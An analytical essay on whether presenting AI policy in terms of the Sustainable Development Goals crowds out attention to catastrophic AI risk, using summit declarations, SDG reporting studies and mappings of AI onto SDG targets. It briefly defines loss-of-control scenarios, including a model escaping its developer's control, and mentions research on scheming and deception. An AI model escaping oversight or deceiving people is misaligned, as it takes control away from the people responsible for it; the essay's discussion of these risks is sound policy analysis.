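# Does framing AI safety around development goals crowd out concern about catastrophic risk?

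## What would count as crowding out?

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, UK government, 2023). In February 2026, 90 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration at the fourth summit in the series, in New Delhi. The text of that declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

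Governments, UN bodies and companies increasingly justify their AI programmes by what these do for growth, health, education and access to technology. A development framing presents AI policy mainly in these terms, whether or not it cites the UN's development goals. Some people fear that this framing displaces the risk of an AI catastrophe from agendas and budgets. Others answer that it draws in governments that would otherwise ignore the subject. No known study tests either claim directly, and comparing the two declarations cannot settle the question, because the host, the guest list and the politics of AI all changed between them.

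### The Sustainable Development Goals

The most widely shared list of development aims is the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which all 193 UN member states adopted in 2015 to be met by 2030. There are 17 goals, such as ending poverty, and 169 targets under them, according to Development and Cooperation's *Global development goals*. Each target is a specific aim. For example, Target 1.1 in the United Nations' *Global indicator framework for the Sustainable Development Goals* is to eradicate extreme poverty everywhere by 2030. An indicator is the statistic that tracks a target, in this case the proportion of people living below the international poverty line. The UN Statistics Division's *SDG Indicators* page lists 234 distinct indicators in 251 entries, because 13 of them appear under two or three targets.

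The Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs), a group of statisticians, drew up the indicators, and the UN General Assembly adopted them in July 2017. National statistical offices supply figures, international agencies are responsible for particular indicators, and the UN publishes a global progress report each year. Governments also write their own accounts, called voluntary national reviews, which leave room for selective reporting. The data still have large gaps. The latest UN progress report had trend data for 139 of the 169 targets (United Nations, 2026).

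The United Nations' *Note to the reader* (2025), at the front of an earlier progress report, states that the choice of indicators in that report implies no order of priority, since all goals and targets matter equally. But in the IAEG-SDGs' *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a team of 26 experts concluded that indicators "shape policy dialogue, guide attention, and translate broad goals into actions". Many of these experts helped to build the framework, and they based their conclusion on their judgement as practitioners, without measuring where officials' attention went. If they are right, it matters that none of the 17 goals concerns AI.

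### Catastrophic risk and the meaning of "AI safety"

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance of very large-scale harm, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Existential risk is its extreme case, in which humanity dies out or loses its future for good. Hundreds of AI experts signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (reproduced in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that began with the Bletchley summit, defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

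Lawmakers have put the bar much lower than extinction. Under the State of California's SB 53 (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
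- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

A government could take the Californian kind of catastrophe very seriously and still think talk of extinction far-fetched.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) therefore argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This principle does not determine how much time or money an agenda should give to catastrophic risk, but it does rule out giving it none by default.

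A harder problem in measuring attention is that "AI safety" has at least two meanings. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define the broad one, which they call the Safety Conception: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. This covers work on biased hiring software as well as work on engineered pandemics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think most researchers would accept this definition if asked, yet many of those researchers speak and act as though the field were about catastrophic risks from future systems. The narrower usage goes back to the field's origins, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superhuman AI as a threat to human existence.

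Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad meaning because it makes people judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, add the tactical argument that equating safety with existential risk may lead people who doubt that risk to resist safety measures altogether. In their review of 383 papers, the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, problems far removed from extinction. But their search ended on 1 November 2023, drew mainly on peer-reviewed work, and left out the online forums where some of the communities most concerned with existential risk hold their discussions. The review therefore shows that a lot of safety research has other motives, but it is much weaker evidence of how much attention existential risk receives overall.

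Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used the narrow meaning and still ran into the problem. They had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking papers on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers across the six years, only 28 (1.3%) were classified under control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biorisk. Silva and Oduro treat those 28 as all the field's work on catastrophic risk. That seems too low, because their definition of safety research includes aligning and interpreting highly capable systems to guard against loss of control, yet they leave out interpretability (761 papers) and alignment training (398). Including both would raise catastrophic risk's share of safety research from 1.3% to more than half.

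The term "security" adds to the confusion. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction, and secure if it resists technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead limits safety to unintended harm. Under either definition, a government can endorse secure AI, as the signatories did in New Delhi, without taking a position on loss of control. How often the word "safety" appears is therefore weak evidence for or against crowding out, and a reader has to check which harms a text covers.

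### Framing, mapping and bundling

Three practices tie AI to development, and they may have different effects. One is framing, which is a matter of emphasis. India organised the 2026 summit around "people, planet, and progress" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), so delegates knew what the meeting was for before any drafting began.

Mapping means listing which goals or targets a programme serves. Suppose a government pays for an AI service that advises farmers by phone, and lists it under target 1.1, which covers extreme poverty. The listing classifies the programme but doesn't show whether anyone became less poor or what risks the underlying model carries.

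Bundling puts safety aims and development aims into one agenda, text or budget. The UN did this when it created a single scientific panel, which DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) describes as advising on the "risks, opportunities, and societal impacts of AI". The resolution that created the panel also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) reports that the Dialogue's July 2026 meeting in Geneva took up both benefits and "catastrophic harm". The Bletchley signatories also bundled the two aims, invoking the SDGs two paragraphs before they warned of catastrophe, so mentioning development in a text does not by itself crowd out the warning.

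### Shares, hours and causes

Crowding out occurs when the development framing reduces the attention, commitments or money that catastrophic risk receives. Crowding in occurs when the framing increases them. Dilution is a weaker notion. It occurs when catastrophic risk's share of an agenda or budget shrinks, for whatever reason, while the absolute amount holds steady or grows.

An example with invented numbers shows how easily people confuse them. One summit spends its entire 10-hour programme on catastrophic risk. The next summit takes up development and runs to 70 hours. The table shows three ways the second programme might look.

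| Invented programme | Hours on catastrophic risk | Total hours | Share | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summit | 10 | 10 | 100% | |
| Second summit, hours steady | 10 | 70 | 14% | 0 |
| Second summit, hours fall | 4 | 70 | 6% | −6 |
| Second summit, hours rise | 15 | 70 | 21% | +5 |

Catastrophic risk's share of the time falls sharply in every version of the second summit. Someone who looked only at shares would conclude that it had lost badly, even where delegates spent 50% more time on it. The 10-hour and 15-hour versions are cases of dilution, and the 15-hour version may also be a case of crowding in. On these figures, only the drop to 4 hours could be crowding out. Dilution can still do harm if ministers attend the opening sessions and leave before the specialist ones, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

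Real agendas have grown in roughly this way. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the first summit was a closed event on AI risks, while the summit in India admitted 300,000 people. Comparing shares between two gatherings so different in size would mean little.

Nor does the fall to 4 hours prove that development was to blame. The right comparison is with what the same actors would have done without the development framing, and the previous summit is only a rough guide to that. Write the effect of the framing as

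effect = hours with the framing − hours the same actors would have given without it.

Suppose interest in catastrophic risk was fading anyway, and without the development theme the organisers would have given it 2 hours. Then 4 hours means an effect of +2, which is crowding in, even though the total fell from 10. If they would have given it 9 hours, the effect is −5, which is crowding out. Crowding out can also happen when the total stays at 10 hours. If alarm about AI was rising and the organisers would otherwise have set aside 12, the framing reduced the time by 2 hours, but a before-and-after comparison would show no change.

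Nobody can observe how much attention catastrophic risk would have received without the development framing, so a claim of crowding out depends on ruling out other explanations. The New Delhi summit has at least two. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said there that "we totally reject global governance of AI", and TIME described the summit as being as much a trade fair and an advertisement for the host as a venue for diplomacy. If the US would have refused strong language on safety under any theme, the development theme was not what kept that language out. Work on catastrophic risk may also move to another venue, such as the network of government safety institutes that grew out of the early summits, in which case the hours spent on it would fall at the summits but not in total.

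The comparison has to be repeated for each outcome, because what people say, promise and fund can change independently. Talk is the easiest of these to count, but it isn't binding. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns over AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Those concerns could as easily be about job losses as about losing control of AI.

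Promises vary in strength. Companies at the New Delhi summit made voluntary commitments, including one to produce evidence on AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and imposes civil penalties if they do not. Spending is the most telling outcome, though announcements can make it hard to measure. Fortune (2026) put a "200 billion boost" in its headline on the close of the New Delhi summit, but pledged money may not be spent, and investment in AI is not the same as funding for AI safety.

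A development framing could change these outcomes in several ways. Agenda time is limited, so unless the organisers lengthen the programme, an hour on skills or internet access leaves delegates an hour less to discuss loss of control. Officials who must answer for measured tasks, such as progress on the SDG indicators, may neglect unmeasured work. A text that more parties have to accept tends to lose whatever any of them dislikes. The Oman Observer reported that India's government held back the New Delhi declaration for a day to maximise the number of signatories. People may also have a limited capacity for worry, so that concern about poverty or exclusion leaves less for catastrophe. Wider coalitions have the opposite effect, since a government that comes for access to computing power may stay for the talks on safety. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked these two subjects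 in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues.

Critics of the focus on catastrophe have long made the reverse charge. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety has drawn political attention away from harms that people already suffer, and in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to talk about present dangers instead of doomsday. Price replied to *Nature* that societies can attend to both, and that it makes sense to study them together because time and money are finite. He argues from the principles of risk management and does not measure whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another.

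## What do governments and companies leave out when they report against the SDGs?

Governments and companies began reporting on the SDGs years before the first AI summit. Their reports are relevant to one step in the argument for crowding out, the claim that organisations which adopt a development agenda attend to the parts that suit them and neglect the rest. If they skip goals they have formally endorsed, they may find it even easier to skip catastrophic risk from AI, which is not among the goals.

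### Governments put poverty and growth first

Forestier and Kim (2020), in *Cherry-picking the Sustainable Development Goals*, analysed voluntary national reviews, which governments write themselves, from 19 countries at different income levels. Governments prioritised two goals far more widely than the others: SDG 1, on ending poverty, and SDG 8, on economic growth and decent work. Many countries favoured these two regardless of income, according to GlobalGoals' *Research shows national governments cherry picking SDGs*, a summary from the research project behind the study. The goals are meant to count equally, but GlobalGoals concedes that a single country may have good reason to concentrate on a few. If most countries concentrate on the same two, however, the world may fall behind on the others.

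*Prioritisation of SDGs* (Forestier, 2019), the master's thesis from which the article grew, distinguishes between explicit and implicit priorities. A government makes a priority explicit by writing it into a development plan, and shows an implicit one through its actions, such as the policies it designs and the projects it carries out. A content analysis of national reviews mainly captures what governments state. Forestier found that no single goal stood out in past policy trends, though goals related to infrastructure did better than others. A government that puts poverty first in its review may therefore not have done more about poverty than about roads or power stations.

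Forestier and Kim looked more closely at Bhutan and Vietnam to find out where the priorities came from. In both countries, the favoured goals matched long-standing national objectives that senior politicians had set. GlobalGoals calls this path dependency, meaning that earlier choices constrain later ones. The explanation fits the wider pattern, since reducing poverty and raising growth were the twin aims of development policy long before 2015.

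However, two countries are weak evidence for a general explanation, and the thesis found several motives, some domestic and some international. International organisations can help write a country's development plan and can choose which projects to support, so some apparent national priorities may be those of funders.

*2021 Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs) Reports*, a later count by the UN Committee for Development Policy, covered 41 countries. Their reviews were least likely to address the goals closest to the environment, including those on cities, oceans and life on land. Much of the benefit of protecting an ocean or preventing an AI catastrophe goes to other countries and later generations. That may be why such subjects are easy to omit, although the count doesn't include reasons.

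Governments reported least on the individual targets for technology transfer, capacity building, and fair terms of globalisation and trade. Hosts of AI summits promise similar things when they speak of wider access to AI. Many governments therefore leave out of their development reports the subjects that a development framing of AI puts first.

### Companies choose different goals

Companies also report selectively, but in a different way from governments. *Business reporting of Sustainable Development Goals* (Thammaraksa, Gebara and colleagues, 2024) covers a sample of about 8,500 companies, most of them large, from a commercial database. The database uses companies' own disclosures to record whether each company has a process to support each goal. The share of companies reporting on the goals rose from 8.9% in 2019 to 41.3% in 2021, and those that reported typically chose between six and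 ten of the 17 goals.

Companies reported most on growth and decent work, followed by climate action, responsible consumption and production, health, and gender equality. Poverty, one of the two goals that governments favour, was among the five that companies reported on least, along with hunger, oceans, life on land, and water. In 2021, 2,988 companies reported on growth and decent work, but only 1,130 reported on poverty. Of the companies that reported on poverty, 93% also reported on growth, while 35% of those that reported on growth also reported on poverty.

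This contrast is some evidence that existing priorities shape what governments and companies report. Both had the same 17 goals to choose from, and each group picked those closest to what it was already doing. Thammaraksa and colleagues suggest that the popular goals fit companies' ordinary operations, existing regulation and international initiatives such as the Paris Agreement on climate change.

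A company might also pick the goals on which it performs well, in which case readers could at least learn something about its performance from its choice. Thammaraksa and colleagues compared companies' reporting with 24 measures of environmental, social and governance performance, which covered 11 of the goals. They considered both the level of performance and whether it had improved from one year to the next. They found a disconnect between performance and reporting, and concluded that companies may be choosing goals arbitrarily. But they also cite Nicolò and others, who found a positive correlation between disclosure and performance, particularly among strong performers in industries where sustainability is a sensitive issue.

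### Harms are missing more often than goals

A company can report on every SDG and still leave out the harm it does. KPMG's *The move to mandatory reporting* (2024) surveyed the world's 250 largest companies and 5,800 others in national samples. Of the largest companies that report on sustainability, 74% used the SDGs. Only 8% reported negative as well as positive effects on the goals, up from 6% in 2022. In the national samples, 12% did, up from 10%.

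KPMG says reporting only positive effects is much more common, but does not say how many companies do it. Subtracting 8% from 100% would probably overstate the share, because about a quarter of these companies did not use the goals. KPMG concludes that many companies use targets based on the goals mainly for marketing.

The survey also found that most companies include all 17 goals in their reports. That is more than the six to ten that Thammaraksa and colleagues found, though KPMG surveyed leading companies and may have counted passing mentions. If KPMG is right, cherry-picking among goals is a smaller problem than failing to report harm within each goal. This matters for AI because technology, media and telecommunications companies were the heaviest users of the SDGs in KPMG's national samples, at 83%. An AI developer that reports only its good effects on health would leave out the dangers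 of its models even if the UN added a goal on AI safety.

*Accounting for the Sustainable Development Goals* examined SDG claims in the 2022 reports of the FTSE 100, the hundred most valuable companies on the London Stock Exchange. It found 75 reports that mentioned the SDGs and coded the relevant sentences by hand. The table shows how the number of companies falls as the criteria get stricter.

| What the company's report contained | Share of the 75 companies |
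|---|---|
| Climate action as a goal it contributes to | 86% |
| Growth and decent work as a priority | 78% |
| Responsible consumption and production as a priority | 71% |
| Figures to support its action on a goal | 25% |
| Specific targets under its chosen goals | 23% |
| A mention of the SDGs by the chair or chief executive | 21% |
| An analysis of its impact on its chosen goals | 4% |

The researchers also scored the tone of each passage from −1 (wholly negative) to +1 (wholly positive). The overall score was +0.53, so positive material made up about 77% of the weighted total. The scoring depended on judgement. The lead author did the first round of coding, and the other three reviewed it.

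Their reading of the reports supports the idea of relabelling. Many companies attached several goals to initiatives they already had. British American Tobacco, for example, wrote that it had "mapped our Sustainability Agenda to the eight SDGs" most relevant to its business and stakeholders, which shows that the company had an agenda first and then found goals to match it.

Bad faith only partly explains why companies leave targets out, because governments drew up the targets largely for themselves. One target under the climate goal, for example, requires integrating climate measures into national policy, which a company cannot do. Only two of that goal's eight indicators fall directly within a company's reach. But the researchers found thin reporting even on targets that suit companies well, such as cutting waste or ending forced labour and child labour.

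### When selective reporting becomes SDG washing

Critics call the worst cases SDG washing. *SDGwashing* (Ferrón Vílchez, Ortega Carrasco and Serrano Bernardo, 2022) uses the term for companies that market their positive contribution to some goals while ignoring their negative effect on others. It also cites a broader definition by van Zanten and van Tulder, under which a company uses the goals as "an excuse for malpractice or as a cover up for modest efforts". This includes companies that do no particular harm but claim credit for doing very little.

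Ferrón Vílchez and colleagues tested for washing among 97 multinationals in the FTSE 100. They used the goal on clean water to represent environmental aims and the goal on growth and decent work to represent social ones. A company counted as pursuing a goal if it met enough of the related yes-or-no items in a financial database. They then compared this with the company's environmental performance, measured by its greenhouse gas emissions relative to revenue and its climate score from the Carbon Disclosure Project, which grades how well companies manage their environmental impact.

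Ferrón Vílchez and colleagues expected companies with lower emissions to be more likely to pursue the water goal, but the simple correlations showed the opposite. On a scale from −1 to +1, pursuing the water goal had a correlation of −0.41 with doing well on emissions and +0.31 with the climate management score. Companies that pursued the goal thus tended to have better-rated climate management but higher emissions for their size. The researchers concluded that SDG washing exists in international business.

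The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Companies in heavily polluting industries were more likely to pursue the water goal, but a chemicals manufacturer has good reason to manage its water whatever it emits. The regressions adjust for industry only by dividing companies into more and less polluting. More seriously, the database records policies, such as a ban on child labour, whether or not the company presents them as a contribution to the SDGs. The study therefore found a mismatch between companies' policies and their emissions, but to establish SDG-washing it would also need evidence of what the companies claimed about the goals.

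In *SDG walking or washing?*, Costa, Tiburzi and colleagues (2025) try to measure the gap more directly. They propose two indices of SDG reporting and treat a discrepancy between them as a sign of symbolic reporting. *The Language of Greenwashing* (2026) points out that existing measures rarely focus on what reports omit about the SDGs. This is a serious limitation for the question here, because researchers can count the goals in a report much more easily than they can find out what a company did and chose not to mention.

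None of these studies tracks whether a company's other work shrank. The University of Waterloo's *SDG-washing found among Canada's top companies* comes closest, describing a study of 58 leading private-sector companies. Over a decade, more of them committed to the SDGs while their investment in communities fell as a percentage of net profit after tax.

Crowding out would produce this pattern, but so would dilution if profits grew faster than community spending. Even if the amounts also fell, the timing alone would not show that the SDG commitments caused the drop. Companies may have cut community spending for other reasons and adopted the goals because other companies were doing so.

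### The goals changed talk more than budgets

If the SDGs were pushing other work aside, they would have to be moving money, staff or rules. Biermann, Hickmann and Sénit (2022), in *The Sustainable Development Goals as a Transformative Force?*, summed up an assessment in which 61 scholars reviewed more than 3,000 scientific articles on the goals' political effects. The assessment distinguished three main types of effect:

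- **Discursive effects** are changes in debate, as when a minister cites the goals in a speech or a policy document.
- **Normative effects** are changes in laws, regulations and policies that governments make because of the goals.
- **Institutional effects** are new departments, committees or programmes, or changes to existing ones.

The scholars found that the goals had mainly discursive effects, with some normative and institutional ones. Governments increasingly refer to the goals, and officials often use them to justify reforms, but studies rarely show that the goals prompted a major reform. Many of the new government bodies reproduce earlier structures and priorities or lack the power to change much. Biermann and colleagues cite Forestier and Kim to support the view that governments implement the goals they already favoured.

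Biermann and colleagues found hardly any evidence that governments significantly reallocated funding to implement the goals, either at home or in international cooperation. They found limited exceptions in some cities and other local authorities. They also found little evidence that the UN system, which created the goals, had made large changes to its mandates, working practices or allocation of resources.

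The scholars relied on other people's judgements of cause and effect, and in many of the studies they reviewed, researchers credited the SDGs with any change in the right direction after 2015. That method would tend to exaggerate the goals' influence, which makes their finding of small effects more believable. But a lack of evidence that budgets changed doesn't prove that they stayed the same, and the review covered literature only up to 2021.

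*Is goal-setting an effective strategy for global sustainability governance?* (Hickmann, Senit and Sun 2026), which shares two authors with the 2022 assessment, introduces seven new studies and describes the SDGs as in serious crisis. The world is not on track to meet them, and governments in the United States and Argentina have turned against them. The new studies also report evidence of efforts to build the goals into institutions and policies at several levels, though these vary widely between places. The 2022 assessment's categories would include these as normative and institutional effects, so the goals have produced more than talk.

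A government may write a goal into policy without spending anything on it. Elder (2025), in *Accelerating Progress on SDGs Requires Greater Analysis of Countries' SDG Implementation Policies*, argues that inadequate policies and budgets could be an important reason the SDGs are off track, and that national reviews should concentrate on policies and budgets. Until they do, the reviews will be a poor source of information about work that governments have cut.

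### Why an omission does not show crowding out

Three hypothetical governments publish identical reports on AI and development. The reports describe a farm advice service and a programme for rural clinics, but don't mention catastrophic risk. Government A has never employed anyone to work on that risk. Government B has a team in its security ministry, but nobody thought to list it in a report about development. Government C had a similar team and closed it to pay for the farm service.

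Only Government C is a case of crowding out, and even there one would have to show that the development agenda caused the closure. Someone who read only the reports could not tell the three governments apart. The studies of SDG reporting have the same problem. They show that organisations choose flattering or familiar goals, but not that they stop doing things they would otherwise have done.

Given what is known about the SDGs, Government A is the most likely of the three. If governments mostly relabel what they already do, their silence on catastrophic risk probably reveals neglect that predates the goals, so the goals did not cause it. The SDGs have also barely moved money towards poverty, their first goal, so they are unlikely to cause large cuts elsewhere. The same reasoning should temper hopes of crowding in. If the UN adopted a goal on AI safety after 2030, governments would probably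 mention it in speeches well before they changed their budgets.

This reassurance may not fully apply to AI, because path dependency limits change only where policies already exist. Governments had health ministries and anti-poverty programmes long before 2015, with staff and budgets to defend, so the SDGs had little room to change their course. But few governments had any policy on catastrophic AI risk when they began to present AI as a tool of development. Adopting that framing while officials are still deciding what an AI ministry is for could have much more influence than the SDGs had on established departments. Evidence about the SDGs cannot rule this out, since it comes almost entirely from older fields of policy.

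The finding that the SDGs mainly affect talk is evidence against the fear that a development framing will take money away from AI safety. But much of what happens at a summit is talk, in the form of speeches, agendas and declarations. A development framing could therefore push catastrophic risk out of a declaration even if safety budgets stayed the same.

The framing could also make governments less accountable for catastrophic risk, even if they do as much about it as before. Biermann and colleagues found that civil society groups in several countries have used the SDGs to hold governments to their promises. A campaigner can point to the target on extreme poverty and ask what the government has done about it. Campaigners cannot do the same for loss of control over AI, because governments have made no promises about it under the SDGs. If governments come to judge their AI programmes mainly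 by the goals, officials who neglect catastrophic risk will have less to answer for.

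## What happens to catastrophic risk when AI programmes are mapped onto the SDGs?

An organisation needs some view of how AI affects each goal before it can list the goals that an AI programme serves. Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) examined AI's effects on all 17 goals and 169 targets in *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. The ten researchers came from engineering and the natural and social sciences, and relied on their own expertise. For each target, they asked whether there was published evidence that AI could help to meet it, and whether there was any that AI could hinder it.

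For each goal, one or more researchers searched the literature, and a colleague who had taken no part in the search then challenged their reasoning until they agreed. A single published study was enough to record a link between AI and a target, although nearly all targets had several. AI could be recorded as both helping and hindering the same target. For target 1.1, on extreme poverty, AI can help by finding poor areas in satellite images and hinder by raising the qualifications that jobs require.

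Vinuesa and colleagues found evidence that AI could help achieve 134 SDG targets (79%) and hinder 59 (35%). In their 2019 preprint, they had counted 128 and 58.

The published version also weighted the evidence. Studies with sophisticated data and generalisable results had a weight of 1, data-based studies of narrower scope 0.75, anecdotal studies 0.5, and purely theoretical or speculative ones 0.25. With these weights, the share of SDG targets that AI could help fell from 79% to 71%, a drop of about a tenth, and the share it could hinder fell from 35% to 23%, a drop of about a third. Vinuesa and colleagues suspect that the literature favours benefits, because researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good results and harms may take longer to discover.

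### What the count leaves out

Vinuesa and colleagues did not accept educated guesses, media reports or public beliefs as evidence. The rule is sensible for most purposes, but a case study of humanity losing control of AI cannot be written before it happens. They did accept laboratory results and reports from governments and UN bodies, so researchers who repeated the exercise today could cite tests of whether models help with weapons, or the International AI Safety Report. A harm with neither a precedent nor a laboratory test could count only as theory, at a quarter of the full weight.

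The count also ignores severity. A target that AI makes slightly harder to meet counts the same as one it makes impossible to meet. This matters most for an event that would prevent all the goals from being met.

Suppose the researchers had accepted a theoretical paper on human extinction and recorded it against all 169 targets. Only the heaviest reference on each side of a target counts, so the paper would change nothing for the 59 targets that already had evidence of harm. It would add 0.25 to each of the other 110:

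110 × 0.25 ÷ 169 ≈ 0.16

If the weighted share is the average weight across all targets, hindrance would rise from 23% to about 39%, while help would stay at 71%. Someone who read only the totals would conclude that AI was good for development on balance, even though the data included human extinction.

Many of the official indicators have a related weakness because they are proportions. A disaster that killed rich and poor at the same rate would not change the proportion of people in extreme poverty.

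The researchers did consider catastrophic risk. One of them was Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. They argued that the more society relies on AI to meet the goals, the more it needs safety research, and they described work on catastrophes from a systemic fault in AI as crucial. The preprint's call for safety research does not include that last point, so the warning grew between the two versions along with the count of benefits, and the mapping did not crowd it out. But the totals are in the abstract and the warning is in the discussion of research gaps, which makes it easy to cite one without the other.

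### Which targets could cover an AI catastrophe?

None of the 169 SDG targets mentions AI, so anyone who wants to classify catastrophic risk under the SDGs has to find a target worded broadly enough to cover it. The table lists the most likely candidates, paraphrased from the UN's global indicator framework, with their accompanying statistics.

| Target | What it asks for | What its indicators cover | How well an AI catastrophe fits |
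|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Resilience of poor and vulnerable people to climate extremes and other shocks and disasters | Disaster deaths, economic losses, disaster plans | Partly: it covers coping with a disaster more than preventing one |
| 3.d | Early warning, reduction and management of national and global health risks | Preparedness for health emergencies, resistant infections | Well for an engineered pandemic, badly for anything else |
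| 9.1 | Reliable and resilient infrastructure | Rural roads, passenger and freight volumes | Partly, for a cyberattack on a power grid |
| 9.5 | More research and better industrial technology | Research spending, number of researchers | Safety research fits, but so does research that adds to the danger |
| 16.1 | Less violence and fewer deaths from it | Homicides, conflict deaths, experience of violence | An AI-assisted attack fits, once people have died |
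| 16.6 | Effective, accountable and transparent institutions | Government spending against budget, satisfaction with services | Loosely, for an AI regulator |
| 16.8 | A larger role for developing countries in global governance | Membership and votes in international organisations | Covers a seat at talks on AI, whatever the talks are about |
| 16.a | Stronger national institutions to prevent violence and fight terrorism and crime | Independent human rights institutions | Well for bioterrorism in wording, not at all in measurement |

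Pandemic risk fits the SDGs best, because target 3.d covers global health risks whether or not a model helped someone design the pathogen. Loss of control fits worst, because no target clearly covers it. A government could claim that an agency working on it serves target 16.6, which calls for effective, accountable and transparent institutions, but it could make the same claim about an agency unrelated to AI, such as a tax office.

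SDG targets are often worded much more broadly than their indicators measure. A government could do excellent work against AI-assisted terrorism under target 16.a without changing the target's indicator, which records whether the country has an independent human rights institution. Mapping AI programmes to targets would therefore allow more work on catastrophic risk to be included than mapping them to indicators.

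Authors can also leave catastrophic risk out of a mapping on purpose. In *People, Power, and AI*, a paper prepared with support from the UN Foundation and the UN Economic Commission for Europe, Melamed and Ladd (2026) sort 16 of the goals into four clusters, each with one main challenge: inequality, accountability, trust or resources. They leave out Goal 17 because it cuts across the rest. The cluster on governance and security deals with deepfakes, surveillance and false information. They state that their framing excludes autonomous weapons, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and existential risk because they want to examine present challenges.

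Melamed and Ladd state this exclusion openly, so it is hard to call it crowding out. They think existential risk is one of two narratives that dominate UN debates on AI, the other being lack of access in poorer countries. They wrote about what lies between the two because they thought it had received too little attention. Still, they offer their framework as a guide for the next UN development agenda. If officials adopted it without reading the paragraph on exclusions, they would be planning AI policy with a framework that omits the worst outcomes.

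One can also start from the risks and ask which goals each would damage. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (2025), Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan tabulate examples of systemic AI risks that threaten the SDGs. They argue that unchecked risks could undo progress on the goals, so a government that cares about development has reason to invest in safety. In *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries (Extended Abstract)* (2025), Wiaterek and Perlo call the choice between safety and development a false dichotomy.

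A mapping that starts from the risks can handle an event that would defeat all the goals, because a single entry can list all 17. This approach works best for harms whose financial cost has already been estimated. Wiaterek and colleagues cite a 2022 ransomware attack that hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost about 2.4% of annual GDP. They also put the cost of cybercrime in Africa in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, but those two numbers cannot both be right, because the continent's GDP is in the trillions of dollars. For loss of control, there is no cost estimate to cite, so the case rests on argument.

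### A farm service and a weapons-testing laboratory

A hypothetical government runs two AI programmes of equal cost. One advises farmers on their crops by phone in several languages. The other is a laboratory that tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Staff on both programmes have to fill in the same form at the end of the year. All the numbers in this example are invented.

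| | Crop-advice service | Weapons-testing laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Closest targets | 2.3, on the productivity and incomes of small farmers; 1.1, on extreme poverty | 3.d, on health risks; 16.a, on terrorism |
| Work in the first year | Advice to 200,000 farmers in six languages | Tests of 12 models |
| Result | Yields 8% higher than on similar farms without the service | Dangerous help from two models, whose developers then tightened their safeguards |
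| Official indicators it could move | Farm output and income, poverty | Research spending, under target 9.5 |

The SDG indicators would capture very little of what the laboratory has to report. Its only contribution to the statistics is its research spending, which would count the same if the money had gone towards making models more dangerous. The laboratory may also have to keep its most important findings secret, since a public account of which model helped with which step could help an attacker.

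Suppose the laboratory halves the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. That saves an average of 500 lives a year. Over ten years, the chance of no attack is about 99.0% without the laboratory and 99.5% with it. The mortality statistics will almost certainly look the same either way, so a minister who wants proof of impact will not find it in them.

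The farm service's failures are also easier to find and fix. Melamed and Ladd report that some AI products for farmers have failed to recognise common crop diseases or pests that were missing from their training data. An evaluator could discover such a fault within a season or two and have it fixed. If the laboratory misses a dangerous capability, the public may not learn of it until someone uses it in an attack.

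This does not show that the SDGs explain why governments neglect such laboratories. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, assessed 141 countries in the Global South. Only 27% had a national AI strategy, and none of the strategies addressed biosecurity. In most of these countries, a development framing could not have removed biosecurity from the AI strategy, because there was no strategy. Governments that had one may have left biosecurity out because they lacked expertise, or because they thought it was a matter for the countries that build the models.

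### Which goals dominate the catalogues?

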